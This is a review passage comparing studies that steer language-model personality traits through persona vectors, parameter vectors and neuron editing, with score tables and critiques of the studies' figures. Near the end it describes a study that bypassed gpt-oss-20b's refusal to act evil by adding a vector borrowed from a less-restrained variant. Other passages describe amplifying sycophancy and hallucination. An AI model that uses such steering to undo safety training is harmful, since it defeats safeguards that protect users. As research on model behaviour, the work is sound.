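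Subtracting a vector can also make a model less capable. The researchers trained models on data that made them more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, then subtracted the matching vector while the models wrote. This reduced the trait but could lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better. The training data then pushed the model less towards the trait, and the finished model ran without steering and kept nearly all of its MMLU score.

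### Ten vectors for five traits

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, made a separate vector for each end of the Big Five traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each vector, they used five pairs of promoting and suppressing prompts, 20 questions to build it and 20 to test it. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how strongly the replies showed the target quality, from 0 to 100. Judge models from Anthropic and Google gave very similar ratings.

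| Vector | Subtracted (α = −1) | No steering | Added (α = 1) | Added twice (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive (high openness) | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent (low openness) | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing (high extraversion) | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
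| Solitary (low extraversion) | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate (high agreeableness) | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm (low neuroticism) | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Subtracting a vector changed the score by more points than adding it for five of the ten vectors, and by fewer for the other five. The dependability score had almost no room to rise, as with prompts for traits a model already shows. Adding the dependability vector therefore had no useful effect, even at double strength, but subtracting it lowered the score by 24.6 points.

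The two vectors for a trait pointed in roughly opposite directions but were not interchangeable. After the dependable vector was removed, the model still scored 68.9 for dependability. Adding the careless vector raised its carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8. The first change made the model less dependable, while the second made it plainly careless, which resembles the difference between a negation prompt and an opposite-pole prompt.

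Comparisons between vectors are only approximate. The length of a vector depends on how much the prompts changed the model's activations, so α = 1 can be a stronger push for one quality than for another. The effect also depends on the layer. In a separate test, the careless vector produced a score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25.

Feng and colleagues also had the steered models answer questions adapted from a Big Five questionnaire. For most vectors, the scores had a correlation above 0.9 with α, which they interpret as strong evidence of a linear relationship. But a correlation can be that high even when scores rise unevenly. The careless ratings in the table have a correlation of 0.93 with α, although 81 of the 95.5 points of increase come between α = 0 and α = 1.

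### An audit of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applied persona vectors to a much wider range of traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The 53 traits covered general personality and the conduct of clinicians, primary school teachers and AI agents. A trait counted as "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 by default and steering added no more than 10 points, and as "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10. Most of the rest were classed as "intractable".

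| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (without evil) | 18 | 29 | 5 |

Steering mostly amplified exaggerated or unwelcome styles. The five traits that rose most included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination in Qwen3-8B, and hyperbole, excessive validation and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and ethical, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable and ten undesirable. Six of the desirable traits were natural in both models, but none of the undesirable ones were.

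The cut-offs make part of this pattern unavoidable, because a trait that starts at 95 cannot gain 10 points. More importantly, the researchers added vectors but never subtracted them, so their finding that default traits barely move applies only to increases. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, dependability also barely rose, but it fell easily.

If each trait had its own independent line, vectors should also combine without interfering. They did so under gentle steering in Qwen2.5-7B. With the outgoing vector fixed at α = 1, changing the compassionate vector from −1 to 2 moved extraversion by no more than 1.2 points from its starting value, while agreeableness changed by up to 7.4. The audit tested 171 pairs of vectors in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at α = 2.5. In 40 pairs, each trait scored more than 20 points below the level it had reached alone, and in another 67 one trait dominated.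 Vectors therefore seem to interfere under strong steering, but the models differ, so strength may not be the only reason.

### Subtracting a personality from the parameters

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, worked with parameters instead of activations. They trained ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues that showed a high or low level of one trait. They then subtracted the original model's parameters from each trained copy's parameters to get a personality vector. Adding that vector to the original model at full strength recreates the trained copy, and subtracting it should produce the opposite trait.

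The models answered a 44-item questionnaire in the form of an interview, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Change to the model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-trait vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| None | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Low-trait vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
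| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered every score, as would be expected if the high-trait and low-trait vectors were opposites. Subtracting a low-trait vector should then have raised the scores, but it also lowered all five. The paper's text describes these last changes as increases, although its figures show decreases.

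The same kind of algebra as for persona prompts separates the general shift from subtracting any personality vector, *g*, from the effect on the trait, *s*. *B* is again the baseline, and the assumption is that the high and low vectors differ only in the direction of *s*:

score after subtracting the high-trait vector = *B* + *g* − *s*

score after subtracting the low-trait vector = *B* + *g* + *s*

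Averaged over the five traits, *g* is about −1.0 and *s* is about 0.45. By this estimate, nearly 70% of the drop after subtracting a high-trait vector was unrelated to the trait.

The interview answers suggest that the general shift occurred because the model had partly stopped answering as a person. The system prompt told it to imagine that it was "a real person rather than a language model", but after subtraction it gave disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings." The scoring instructions defined 1 as not showing the trait at all, so a judge could give a disclaimer a very low score for neuroticism or extraversion even though the model had not become calm or introverted.

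Sun and colleagues attribute the poorer conversation to overlap among the ten vectors, which all came from training on dialogue and had cosine similarities above 0.3 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). If the vectors for the high and low ends of a trait contained only that trait, they would point in opposite directions. Subtracting a vector therefore removes some conversational ability along with the trait. Persona vectors avoid much of this problem because they come from comparing two sets of answers from the same model, which cancels out whatever the sets share.

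### Neurons and prompts

*Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* studied individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. The researchers recorded how often each neuron was active while Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered as someone high or low in a trait. They assigned a neuron to the high end if it was active at least 10 percentage points more often in the high condition, and to the low end if it was active at least 10 points more often in the low condition, which gave about 20,000 neurons per trait. To lower a trait, they silenced the high-end neurons and boosted the low-end ones.

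The difference between two averages usually has both positive and negative entries, so the method would find two sets of neurons even if both ends of the trait lay on a single line. Finding two sets therefore doesn't prove that the ends work separately. One plotted neuron is more suggestive, because its values were mostly above zero when the model was agreeable but clustered just below zero when the model was disagreeable, as if the neuron had switched off rather than reversed. Silencing only the high-end neurons would be the closest equivalent to lacking a trait, but the method always combined silencing with boosting.

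The same study compared this method with prompts. A judge model rated answers to about 90 questions per trait, from 1 to 5, for how strongly they showed the requested end of the trait. The published score is the sum for the two ends, so it doesn't show the difference between them, but it limits how large that difference can be. Because neither end can score above 5, a sum of 9.72 would mean the weaker end scored between 4.72 and 4.86, which is half the sum. The table gives these ranges for the weaker end, along with those for persona vectors, which Feng and colleagues tested on the same model and questions.

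| Trait | One-adjective prompt | P² prompt | Neurons | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.72–4.86 | 4.68–4.84 | 4.64–4.82 | 4.69–4.85 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.24–4.62 | 4.24–4.62 | 4.25–4.63 | 4.26–4.63 |
| Extraversion | 4.50–4.75 | 4.46–4.73 | 4.86–4.93 | 4.45–4.73 |
| Neuroticism | 2.18–3.59 | 4.54–4.77 | 4.92–4.96 | 4.79–4.90 |
| Openness | 1.31–3.16 | 4.21–4.61 | 3.50–4.25 | 4.81–4.91 |

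For agreeableness, prompting with a single adjective worked about as well as changing thousands of neurons at both ends of the trait. The simple prompt failed at one end of neuroticism and one end of openness, and the longer P² portrait corrected most of that failure. The scores are summed across both ends, so they don't show which end failed. They also measure only the model's final behavior, not how much it changed, so a good score for dependability could mostly reflect the model's default.

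Feng and colleagues publish separate scores for each end of a trait. Their persona vectors scored 4.46 for dependable and 4.80 for careless; 4.94 for compassionate and 4.75 for antagonistic; and 4.90 for nervous and 4.89 for calm. They attribute the lower score for dependability to a ceiling effect. That would explain a small gain but not a low final score, since a model that starts out dependable should finish near 5.

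Their separate scores for prompts are less reliable. The row for the simple prompt gives 4.77 for both nervous and calm, which adds up to 9.54, the published total for P², instead of 7.18, the published total for the simple prompt. For the neuron method, the two scores are identical for openness (4.25 each) and for neuroticism (4.96 each), as they would be if the totals had been halved. The ranges above avoid this problem.

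Feng and colleagues suggest that safety training protected Qwen2.5-7B from the self-interested vector, which scored only 20.8 out of 100 at double strength. But in Llama-3-8B, their vector for low agreeableness must have scored at least 4.69 out of 5. The models, descriptions and judges differ, so the Qwen result may not reflect a general resistance to disagreeable behavior.

How much neuron steering lowered scores on mathematics and common-sense questions depended more on whether it pushed towards the desirable end of a trait than on whether it pushed towards the high end. Steering towards the less desirable end lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 0.7 for the more desirable end. On CommonsenseQA, the average drops were 2.6 and 0.3. Steering towards the less desirable end lowered scores more for all five traits on both tests,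 including neuroticism, where that end is the high one. Instruction-following scores showed no such pattern.

### From steering to prompts

Steering uses no persona wording when it is applied, so it can help separate a model's starting level of a trait from its understanding of a prompt. Feng and colleagues found the ceiling on dependability when they added a vector, so the ceiling can explain why "you are dependable" has little effect even if the prompt is well worded. If subtracting a vector makes a model less outgoing but "you are not outgoing" does not, the problem is probably how the model handles that sentence.

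Sun and colleagues found that prompting Llama-3.1-8B to have a personality and training a copy to have it produced similar activations when the models answered questionnaire items, with cosine similarities above 0.90 in every layer. When the researchers set all five traits at once, however, questionnaire scores followed the requested levels more closely with prompts (an average correlation of 0.83) than with the best way of combining personality vectors (0.65). The wording of short self-introductions followed the requested levels poorly with both methods (0.29 and 0.30).

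A prompt can also fail even though the model has a usable direction for the trait. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples needed to make a vector, so *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* used one from a version trained to be less restrained. Adding this vector to the original model raised the average evil score as high as 61.6 out of 100. When the model still refused, it often changed course while reasoning, before it gave its answer.

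None of this shows what "you are not extraverted" does inside a model. The suppressing prompts used to compute a persona vector can deny a trait, describe its opposite or forbid the behavior, and averaging over them removes the differences. Reducing a trait by subtracting its vector also doesn't show that a negation prompt would work. Subtraction can push activations further than any sentence would, and part of the drop in the trait may come from damage to the model's ability to hold a conversation.
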